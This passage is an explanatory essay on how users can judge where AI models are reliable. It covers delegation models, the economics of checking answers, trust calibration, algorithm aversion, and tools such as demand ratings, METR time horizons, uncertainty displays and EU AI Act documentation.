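The trap is weaker when the AI improves at tasks similar to those a user already delegates. If it does better than expected on contract summaries, the user may become confident enough to try it on letters that discuss contracts. People also hear about new abilities from colleagues or the news, and can test the AI on questions whose answers they already know. The proof leaves out all of these ways of learning what the AI can do.

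It also assumes that experience carries over only to similar tasks. The experiments on human projection showed that real people generalize much more widely, so success on a hard problem could persuade them to try easier ones they had been avoiding. This would get them out of the trap, but possibly by making them overconfident.

An update can make a model worse at a task. GPT-5 usually passed the car-wash question, but its next two versions always failed it. Gans also assumes that this never happens, which means a user who ignores updates can only miss out. Since updates can make a model better or worse, some of the caution that looks like a trap in Gans's model may be sensible.

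*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar user, who learns from actual results on the tasks they delegate but has only a belief about the AI's average error on the rest. In that model, people's skills improve when they work independently and decay when they delegate. Gans keeps the value of working without AI fixed, so if skills do decay, his model leaves out a benefit of abstaining.

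### Tasks that lie close to what a model knows

The inspection paradox also holds when tasks differ in more ways than their position on a line, as real tasks do. With more dimensions, each known point has a region of tasks around it that are closer to it than to any other known point. These regions vary in size, and a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a large one. The exact formulas may change, so 1/(3L) and the factor of 2 are not estimates for a real model.

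The assumption that the AI interpolates as well as possible is a bigger problem, because it implies that error is always small near a known point. In the riddle experiments described earlier, the better a model had memorised a riddle, the less likely it was to solve an altered copy, so knowing one answer seems to have made the model worse at answering a similar question.

Gans could reply that the altered riddle isn't nearby. Its wording is similar, but it requires a different kind of solution, and distance on the line could reflect that difference. The formula would then hold, but it would be harder to use, because nobody could tell how far a task was from the model's knowledge until they had seen the model succeed or fail. A user going by the wording would still think the model could be trusted with the altered riddle.

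### When most questions are common ones

The inspection paradox makes users worse off only if they choose tasks without regard to what the model knows. But people write more about the subjects they ask about most, so models probably learn those subjects best. GPT-4, for example, decoded the cipher that internet forums use much better than a rare one.

If 80% of someone's requests fell on the 2-metre spans and 20% on the 8-metre ones, their experienced average would be

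0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres

This is less than the engineer's 5 metres, so the bridge would be safer for this person than you would expect from its plain average. They could rely on it blindly if their tolerance were also 6 metres.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), the same working paper under a new title, gives the more general condition. A system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses it for most are the ones it handles worst. The model can't show whether this is true of a given organisation, because that depends on the organisation's own work.

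Benchmarks also differ in how they select tasks. In an appendix to the first version, Gans notes that BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, deliberately includes many rare ones, while Chatbot Arena uses questions that its visitors submit. There is no reason to expect both to overstate models' performance by the same factor.

He recommends weighting a model's score on each kind of task by how often the user needs it. Suppose a model gets 95% of routine letters right and 60% of contract questions. A benchmark that counts both equally would score it at 77.5%. A law office that asks about contracts 80% of the time should expect 67%, while a shop that asks about them 10% of the time should expect 91.5%.

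So if users mostly ask questions that models know well, the factor of 2 disappears, and so does the prediction that organisations will usually adopt AI too early. The blind user's rule still holds in a more general form: blind users should use the AI if its average error on their own tasks is within their tolerance. Seeing the gaps can still only help, because users can ignore them. The abstention trap also still applies, because it depends on which tasks a user tries, and people who stick to common questions learn little about rare ones.

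However, training data doesn't always cover common questions well. The training data for the puzzle-solving model described earlier almost certainly included no puzzles that started one move from the solution, though a person might well try one first.

A user can make a bad bet on a rare request even when common ones are safe. Suppose 95% of someone's requests are common, with an error of one-fifth of their tolerance, and 5% are rare, with an error of six times their tolerance. Each common request is worth +0.8 and each rare one −5, so relying on the AI for everything is worth an average of +0.51 per request. That is better than never using it, but relying on it for a rare request is still a serious mistake. After 20 randomly chosen requests, more than a third of such users would not yet have made a rare one.

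## When is caution reasonable, and when does it cost too much?

In Gans's model, users who can't see the gaps either rely on the AI or do without it. Most real users can also check an answer before using it. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long it takes, how likely an error is and how much harm the error would do.

### The decision to check

Suppose a model is right with probability p. A right answer is worth b more than doing the task without the model, an unnoticed error does harm c, and checking an answer takes effort v. Assume for now that a check catches every error. A user who catches an error does the task without the model, so the answer gains them nothing.

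| Option | Average value per task |
| --- | --- |
| Do the task without the model | 0 |
| Use the answer unchecked | p × b − (1 − p) × c |
| Check the answer first | p × b − v |

Unchecked use beats no use when

p > c/(b + c)

With the payoffs in the assembly-line game described earlier, this formula gives the 80% threshold. Checking beats unchecked use when

(1 − p) × c > v

The left side is the average harm from errors, which is what a perfect check prevents.

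These numbers are invented for illustration. A correct answer saves ten minutes, an unnoticed error takes 200 minutes to fix, and checking an answer takes three minutes. The model is correct 99.5% of the time on 80% of tasks and 87% of the time on the other 20%, for an average of 97%.

A user who can't tell the two kinds of task apart has to treat them all alike. Using every answer unchecked saves an average of

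0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 200 = 3.7 minutes

Checking every answer saves

0.97 × 10 − 3 = 6.7 minutes

A user who can tell them apart would check only the less reliable kind, and would save

0.8 × (0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 200) + 0.2 × (0.87 × 10 − 3) = 8.3 minutes

A user who checks all 100 tasks spends 240 minutes checking the 80 reliable ones. Those checks prevent only about 80 minutes of harm, so most of that time is wasted. But the user doesn't know which 80 tasks are reliable. Caution is still rational, because skipping all the checks would save 300 minutes but allow 600 minutes of harm.

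### What a check costs

Many answers are quick to check, which is a good argument against worrying too much about hidden limits. The table shows the minutes saved per task when only the length of a check differs from the example.

| Length of a check | Check nothing | Check everything | User who can tell the tasks apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 minutes | 3.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 3 minutes | 3.7 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
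| 6 minutes | 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 10 minutes | 3.7 | −0.3 | 7.2 |

When a check takes half a minute, even a user who knows which tasks are reliable should check them all, so a user who doesn't know is no worse off. At six minutes, checking everything is no better than checking nothing. Beyond that, checking everything is worse than checking nothing, and a user who can't tell which tasks are reliable should accept the errors.

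AI products may have caught on first where people could check the output quickly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that early uses clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time. More tasks would then fall into what they call the "runaway risk zone", where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much work is already in that zone.

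The hardest cases are those where checking is slow and a missed error does serious damage. *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, gives the example of structural calculations that look fine for a building that will collapse in the first storm. Suppose a missed error in our example wastes 400 minutes and a check takes 15. The user then loses an average of 2.3 minutes per task without checking and 5.3 with it, so they are better off without the model, even though it is right 97% of the time. If they could recognise the reliable tasks, they would instead gain about 6.4 minutes per task.

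People may also check too little because others bear part of the harm. A lawyer who files an invented citation, for instance, also wastes the time of the judge and the other side. Catalini and colleagues argue that using unverified output can be rational for a firm even when it is bad for society as a whole. In the original example, suppose the user bears only 50 of the 200 minutes lost to an error. Skipping the check is then worth 8.2 minutes to the user, compared with 6.7 for checking, but skipping is worth only 3.7 when everyone's time is counted.

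The time and money needed to check an answer also vary between users. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that both increase where internet connections are unreliable, mobile data is expensive and local reference sources are scarce. The same answer from the same model might therefore be worth checking in one place but not in another.

Two AI systems can be almost equally accurate and still need different amounts of human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. This is probably because reviewers could find one system's errors more easily than the other's, though this explanation isn't in the summary.

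Some checks aren't worth making even when they provide information, because the user would do the same thing whatever the result. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave AI models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. In one example, six of the seven models paid for the test anyway, which raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. The researchers designed the scenarios, so this proportion doesn't measure how often people's checks are pointless. But the principle applies to people too. Someone choosing between two films has little reason to verify a chatbot's plot summaries if they would enjoy either one.

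### What trust requires

The user in the example who expects the model to be right 97% of the time is correct on average but still wastes most of their checking time. Lee and See (2004) have terms for what this user is missing in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They define trust as a person's attitude that something will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is what the person then does, which also depends on factors such as workload and time.

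Trust can be too high or too low. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

The resolution of trust is how finely it distinguishes between levels of ability. The user in the example has no resolution, because they place the same 97% trust in the system on tasks with success rates of 87% and 99.5%. Better resolution would be worth 1.6 minutes per task, the difference between 6.7 and 8.3. Trust can also have functional specificity, which is high when a person trusts a system's functions to different degrees, and temporal specificity, which is high when their trust adjusts as the system's abilities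 change, for instance after an update.

Trust can match a model's ability by luck, so Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if it comes from the model's actual ability to do what the user is trusting it to do. Suppose someone trusts a product because it has a polished interface. They may well be right, since companies with large budgets often build both good interfaces and good models. But if the company made the model worse and left the interface alone, the person's trust wouldn't change, so it isn't warranted. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for this by changing how good the model is and measuring whether people's trust changes too.

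In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations probably produced unwarranted trust in this sense, because they raised people's confidence whether or not the answer was right.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust always concerns a particular promise, which they call a contract, and that people should state it explicitly. In their example, a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time, but a user who knows which cases it tends to get right can trust it on those. On their account, trusting a model to be correct requires being able to see what separates its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than trusting its general performance.

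By that standard, most users can't have warranted trust in the correctness of a general-purpose model as a whole, because capability opacity keeps them from seeing that pattern. Using the model for everything can still make sense if its average error is below Gans's threshold, but that judgment is about many answers together and gives the user no particular reason to believe the next one. Some promises, such as not sharing users' conversations, do cover a whole product, and people can reasonably trust a company to keep those whatever they ask the model to do.

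Users can more realistically decide whether to trust a model on a kind of task, based on its record with that kind of task. Suppose a user has checked 20 answers of one kind and found no errors. A model that is right only 87% of the time on such tasks would have about a 6% chance of producing that record. If the only other possible accuracy were 99.5%, the user could reasonably stop checking. But the accuracy could be anything, and checking in the example is worthwhile unless accuracy exceeds 98.5%. A model with exactly 98.5% accuracy would get 20 answers in a row right about 74% of the time. It would take about 200 correct answers in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

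That record is useful only if the next task is of the same kind. Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks justify trust only if their questions resemble the ones the user will ask. This condition is the weakest point in trusting language models by kind of task, as the altered riddles showed.

Still, some distinctions are easy to apply. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends that students check every reference a model writes from memory. When a tool extracts facts from a paper it has been given, checking a 25% sample is enough for most research purposes, according to the course. Students can follow this advice without predicting which references will be false, because they only need to know whether the tool worked from memory or from a supplied paper.

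Surveys mostly ask about trust in chatbots as a whole. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, an international survey, 20% of respondents trusted answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted the news (NUNS, *2026 Digital News Report*, 2026). In the UK, only 6% trusted chatbots' answers. Among people who actively use chatbots for news, 44% trusted what they got (The Decoder, *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 2026). These figures measure how much people trust chatbots, but not whether that trust is appropriate for a particular task. Someone's general distrust of chatbots might be reasonable for breaking news but excessive for grammar.

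### The case against caution

Users who avoid a model out of caution may never find out how it would have helped them. If the BCG consultants had refused to use GPT-4 because of failures like the brand case, they would have missed the gains it gave them on the shoe tasks.

People can also give up on good tools too easily. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people could let either a statistical model or a human forecaster determine their pay. In the first, 361 participants acted as a business school's admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results, another saw the model's forecasts and results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students.

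The model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even those people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it make forecasts, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that included this comparison. Seeing the human forecaster make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in the human.

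This is good evidence that people can abandon a tool for making mistakes even when the alternative makes worse ones. Its implications for chatbots are less clear. The statistical model did one job, so its record on 15 students was a fair guide to the next ten. A general-purpose model's error on one kind of task may be a poor guide to how it will do on another. In the admissions study, participants also lost only the bonus when a forecast was bad. In terms of the checking decision, c was zero, so the only reason to avoid the model was a belief that they could do better themselves. When errors have serious consequences, a user who starts checking after a mistake may be acting sensibly.

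In some settings, people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation*. A later review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), tried to reconcile this finding with evidence of aversion. According to the review, people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the task needs personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer the human, as MIT's *How we really judge AI* explains.

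Another review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI, a small difference that depended strongly on context. So people do underrely on AI, but this doesn't cancel out overreliance, because the same person can avoid a model where it would help and trust it where it fails.

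In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), participants were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. Chatbot users can edit any answer, so the earlier results may overstate how quickly they would give up on chatbots. The same paper cites a survey of 240 firms in which those that used forecasting algorithms made fewer errors than those that didn't. This is consistent with the idea that avoiding algorithms leads to more errors, but better-run firms may have been more likely to adopt them.

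It is harder to say how much people lose by avoiding chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half never used chatbots. Most of these non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason, although lack of interest was the most common major reason. Three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. These answers don't show what the non-users are missing, because the people who use chatbots are presumably those with the most use for them, and because the first METR trial showed that people can believe AI has saved them time when it has slowed them down.

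### Human experts make mistakes too

A user should compare a model with whoever would otherwise do the work, because it would be unfair to hold the model to a standard that people don't meet. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by an average of 10%. Those algorithms were mostly specialised formulas, not general-purpose models, but the same comparison applies.

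The calculation of when to check the model's work has so far assumed that people never make mistakes. Suppose the user in the original example gets 4% of tasks wrong when working alone. Those errors waste an average of 8 minutes per task, so the value of working without the model falls from 0 to −8 minutes. Unchecked use is now worthwhile when the model is right more than 91.4% of the time, down from 95.2%. A model can therefore be less accurate than the person and still be worth using, because it saves time. Using it unchecked would still be a mistake on the tasks it gets right only 87% of the time.

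Human error is a good reason to use models more, but it only slightly weakens the case for checking them. A user who catches a model's error and redoes the task will get it right 96% of the time, so catching the error saves an average of 192 minutes instead of 200. Over all tasks, checking prevents an average of 5.8 minutes of harm per task instead of 6, and a check still takes three minutes.

The same error can also cost a client less when it comes from a professional, such as an engineer, than from a chatbot, if the client can recover part of the loss from the engineer but not from the chatbot's provider. According to the Straits Times column, it can help on big projects to be able to sue someone who can afford to pay damages.

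### When errors are too rare to notice

The calculations also leave out errors that checks miss. People get worse at spotting something as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching for it, according to research cited in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Someone who has read 50 correct answers in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

If a check catches only a share k of the errors, it is worthwhile when

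k × (1 − p) × c > v

In the original example, checking everything saves more time than checking nothing only if the user catches more than half of the errors. If they catch 40%, checking everything saves 3.1 minutes per task, while checking nothing saves 3.7. A user whose attention has lapsed can therefore spend as long checking as before and get little of the benefit, unless their checks have also become quicker.

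This can also undo some of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 1,000 answers and its user catches 90%, so three get through. A new version makes only 20 errors, but the user relaxes and catches half, so ten get through. Nobody has shown that chatbot users typically relax this much, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a related argument, known to researchers as the irony of automation, about AI systems that act on people's behalf. As these systems become more capable, their overseers get less practice and are less prepared for the rare failures when they are needed most.

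Training may not be enough to keep users from being misled by wrong advice. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians received incorrect recommendations from a language model. Their accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Knowledge of medicine and of AI didn't reliably protect them, though the trial doesn't show that they had become complacent because errors were rare.

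The paper recommends that clinicians form their own judgement before seeing the model's, or in parallel with it, and treat disagreement as a warning. This should make their checks more independent, but it means doing the task themselves. If that takes ten minutes, the model in our example no longer saves any time. The method makes sense when the aim is to reduce errors, as in medicine, but not when it is to finish routine work faster.

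The paper also suggests that reviewers concentrate on cases with warning signs, such as a rare or atypical illness, instead of checking a fixed share. In our example, 13% of answers on the less reliable tasks are wrong, compared with 3% overall. Reviewers who checked only those tasks would find errors more often, which would probably help them stay alert. However, they would have to recognise the risky cases beforehand, and the car-wash question has none of the obvious warning signs.

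### When the user can't judge the answer

People without the expertise to check an answer often judge it by whether it seems right. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant said they checked answers only if they seemed "wrong or unclear". Another was more likely to check when an error would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, or when the answer seemed illogical. Checking more when the stakes are high follows the rule above. But people who check only when an answer seems wrong catch strange errors and miss plausible ones, which are the errors non-experts most need help with.

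Some checks need no expertise. A person with no legal training can look up whether a court case exists, for example, but may be unable to tell whether it supports the argument. Looking up the case catches invented cases but not misread ones. It is still worth doing if it takes a minute, as long as the user doesn't conclude that the whole answer is correct.

Supporting material can help people check a model's answers faster. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared how people verified answers about a document when they had only the document and when they also had relevant passages from it or an explanation written by a model. Both additions made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy overall. But the explanations led people to accept more answers, including wrong ones, while the passages led them to accept fewer. On lists and summaries, accuracy was somewhat lower with either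 addition than with the document alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research that found explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A layperson reading an explanation of a drug interaction usually cannot check the answer that easily.

Using a second model to check the first is inexpensive, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence because the models may share blind spots. The riddle experiments give some reason to worry, since all nine models did worse when the trick was missing. A second model can still catch errors that it doesn't share, but its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source.

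The remaining option is to pay an expert. If the expert has to redo the whole task to check the answer, the user might as well have gone to the expert directly. But many people can't afford one, and their alternative to an unchecked answer may be no help at all. Caution that is sensible for someone with a good doctor may therefore leave them worse off. Suppose going without help loses the user 20 minutes per task in our example. The threshold for unchecked use then falls to 85.7%, so even the less reliable tasks are worth giving to the model.

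But people without an expert usually have other sources, such as a search engine. In the medical-advice experiment, participants who used these sources chose what to do next about as well as those who used a model.

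## Can the boundary be made visible to users?

In the last section's example, a user who could tell which tasks a model handled reliably saved 1.6 minutes more per task than one who checked everything. Researchers, developers and lawmakers have tried to give users that knowledge, for example by predicting whether a model will succeed on a request or by requiring companies to document its limits.

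### Rating tasks by what they demand

DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of American competition maths problems, but a user can't tell from that average whether it will solve a particular problem in the set. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success on individual questions. Four of these researchers had also worked on the 2024 *Nature* study that found no safe zone.

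The method rates questions and models on the same 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

One of their sample questions asks who wrote the Queensberry rules of boxing and offers four names, each with an irrelevant note about the person's age. It scores 2 for attention because the reader has to pick out the answer from these distractions. By the other rubrics, it should score 1 for verbal expression, since the answer is only a letter, and 0 for forming new concepts, since the reader only has to recall a fact. Its unguessability is 75%. A second version adds a needless introduction and four more names, which raises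 the attention score to 3 and the unguessability to about 88%. Most users would consider the two versions the same question.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

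For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each of 15 models. It learned from the demand ratings of 16,108 questions and from whether the model had answered each one correctly. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the wording of the questions, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the calibration error in percentage points:

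| Test questions | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From familiar tasks | 0.839; 1.1 | 0.840; 4.3 | 0.805; 3.2 |
| From new tasks | 0.810; 2.2 | 0.788; 7.5 | 0.740; 4.7 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747; 3.7 | 0.692; 12.1 | 0.480; 11.4 |

The last row is probably closest to ordinary use, where requests rarely resemble benchmark questions. When a question the model got right is paired with one it got wrong, the demand ratings rank the two correctly about three times in four. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Because the calibration error is low, a company could estimate fairly well how many of a thousand requests would fail, but it would have more trouble identifying which ones.

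Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 perform on new tasks. This figure seems to be an AUROC described as accuracy, and an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right. In the 2025 preprint, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

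The method is not yet ready to warn chatbot users. GPT-4o rated the questions, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. But a rater that misses that the car has to be at the car wash would presumably rate that question as easy, and the program would then predict success. The questions are also all text, and few reach level 5. Even at that level, the best models of early 2025 often succeeded, so a late-2026 model might make too few mistakes on these questions for the program to learn where the model fails.

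A prediction also has to match how a product uses the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a task may be hard in one attempt but much easier in several. Suppose a product asks a model five times and returns the most common answer. If the model is right 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the product will be right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the product will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

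Knowing which subjects a model is good at isn't enough to predict how well it will do on a particular task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well models estimate the probability of outcomes without examples to learn from. Their performance varied widely even between tasks based on the same dataset, and expertise in the subject did not explain the differences. Models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were also comparatively unreliable. Probes of a model's activations can predict its success better than the wording of a question can, but users of commercial chatbots can't run them.

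### Task length as a guide

Users can more easily estimate how long a task would take a person. METR's time horizon turns this into a measure of what a model can do. METR times skilled professionals on software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

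On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58, which gives the rest of the curve:

| Time a person needs | Implied chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
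| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

On this curve, the model fails more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person an hour, so a user would be badly wrong to read "nearly five hours" as a limit below which the model is safe. The horizon measures the human labour that the model can replace, not how long the model can work unattended. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

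In a note for METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors warns against reading too much into the figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is also not a fully independent measurement, because it comes from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, which can't fit the easy and hard ends separately. If a model got better at tasks it usually fails, its 80% horizon could fall even though it was no worse at easier ones.

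Many users need much more than 80% reliability. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that number means very little. According to the note, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. A model with a true success rate of 99% would get all 300 right about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score would only just rule out a lower rate. The tasks would also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

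METR (2026) has since expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take at least eight hours, up from 14. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, though a correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. By May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Most of the longer tasks also lack human timings, so METR estimated how long they take.

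Task length is a poor guide outside the field where METR measured it. According to the note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive images poorly. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon for such work would be roughly three to seven minutes. The best models still misread many of the clocks in ClockBench, although people can read a clock in seconds.

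METR's tasks are also tidier than much real work, because they are self-contained and none involves going back and forth with a person. According to the note, a time horizon of a given length therefore doesn't make every shorter task safe to delegate, and some work needs a success rate above 98% to be worth automating. Time horizons are useful for following progress over several years, which is their main purpose. For a single request, a user can learn from them only that a longer job of the same kind is riskier.

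### Warnings inside the answer

A model can also warn the user in the answer itself. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models at the time systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which could lead people to rely too much on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues tested first-person hedges the same year in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. The hedges made people less likely to agree with a system that answered medical questions, and made their own answers more accurate overall.

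More detailed warnings don't necessarily work better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment on how finely an AI should display its uncertainty. One version marked individual tokens in the answer, another marked the relationships the answer asserted, and a third gave the whole answer a single rating.

| Display | Effects reported |
| --- | --- |
| Individual tokens | People agreed with the AI more often |
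| Relationships | People clicked fewer links and searched the web less, said they relied on the AI more, and felt less confident in their final answers |
| Whole answer | People felt less confident in their final answers |

The token display made people more willing to accept answers but no better at finding errors, possibly because highlighting a few words makes everything else look checked. People who saw the relationship display did not agree with the AI more often, but they did less independent checking, perhaps because the display seemed to have done some of it for them.

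A warning can also make people reject right answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and flags 200 as doubtful. Of the flagged answers, 60 are wrong and 140 are right. A user who discards everything flagged avoids 60 errors but loses 140 right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues showed that a doubtful answer can also be the best one available.

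Abstention takes this decision away from the user. If a developer withheld the 200 doubtful answers, the error rate among the answers users see would fall from 10% to 5%, but users would lose 140 right answers without knowing it. A setting that suits a pharmacy would probably annoy someone asking for film recommendations. A product could instead let users choose how sure the model must be before it answers, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.

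This can work even if the model's confidence figures are inaccurate. In the study of probability estimates, individual predictions were typically poorly calibrated, but in many tasks models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities. An estimate of 95% might therefore be safer to act on than one of 55%, even if the true probability isn't 95%. The developer could test where to set the cutoff for each task, then withhold the middling estimates.

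### Showing sources and prompting a check

Some products attach links or quoted passages so that users can check an answer against its source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* found that quoted passages made people less inclined to accept a model's answers. But sources help only if people look at them. People clicked fewer links with the relationship display, which suggests that users could check less when a product adds both sources and uncertainty markings than when it adds sources alone.

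A product can also prompt the user to check particular answers. In the example with 200 flags, suppose each check takes three minutes and always finds any error. An undetected error wastes 200 minutes, as before.

| Answers checked | Time spent | Errors found | Minutes per error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 200 flagged | 600 minutes | 60 | 10 |
| The 800 not flagged | 2,400 minutes | 40 | 60 |

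The flagged answers are the best place to start, but the others are worth checking too, because 60 minutes of checking prevents 200 minutes of wasted time. If each error wasted only 40 minutes, it would be better to stop after the flagged ones. So the same flags could justify skipping most checks in an office where errors waste little time, and none in an office where they waste a lot.

The prompt also has to specify what to look for. A source for every statement in the car-wash answer would not have revealed the mistake. A better prompt for that kind of failure might ask what has to be true when the user arrives. But to write that prompt, a developer would need to anticipate the type of mistake, and a developer who can do that may find it easier to train the model not to make it.

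### Training the user

If the product can't show where the boundary is, an employer could try to teach users where it is, but general instruction has had discouraging results so far. The prompting overview didn't help the BCG consultants with the brand case, and 20 hours of AI literacy training didn't stop physicians from following incorrect recommendations. Users can know that models make plausible mistakes without knowing which answers contain them. The instruction may still have helped in other ways, such as writing better prompts.

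The evidence for practice with feedback is better. Many players in the assembly-line and mathematics games learned where one AI made mistakes on a fixed kind of task, though these games were much simpler than ordinary chatbot use.

This suggests that a law firm, for example, should train its staff on the kinds of request it makes, with answers that someone has already checked. The variation between tasks on the same dataset is a reason to keep the categories narrow. Good results on contract summaries would not justify skipping practice on contract drafting.

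Even then, ordinary practice may not include enough mistakes to learn from. If a model gets 5% of some kind of request wrong, a trainee who tries 20 of them has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors. The trainer could add more failures to the practice set, but trainees might then think the model fails more often than it does, so it would help to tell them the real error rate. The training would need repeating when the model changes, and sometimes when only the software around it does.

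None of these studies tested such training on people's own work. A good trial would measure whether trained users give the model different tasks and catch more errors, since a course could easily make people more confident without changing either.

### What companies have to disclose

Article 53(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to other businesses that intend to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must let those businesses gain "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and meet their own legal duties. The Act also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, which limits how much a company has to reveal.

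The European Union's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, starting with the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system that can include it, its acceptable-use policies, its release date and how it works with other software and hardware. A developer needs these facts but can learn little from them about how reliable the model is on a particular task. A provider could truthfully list "answering questions about images" as an intended task, and the developer would still not know whether the model can read a clock.

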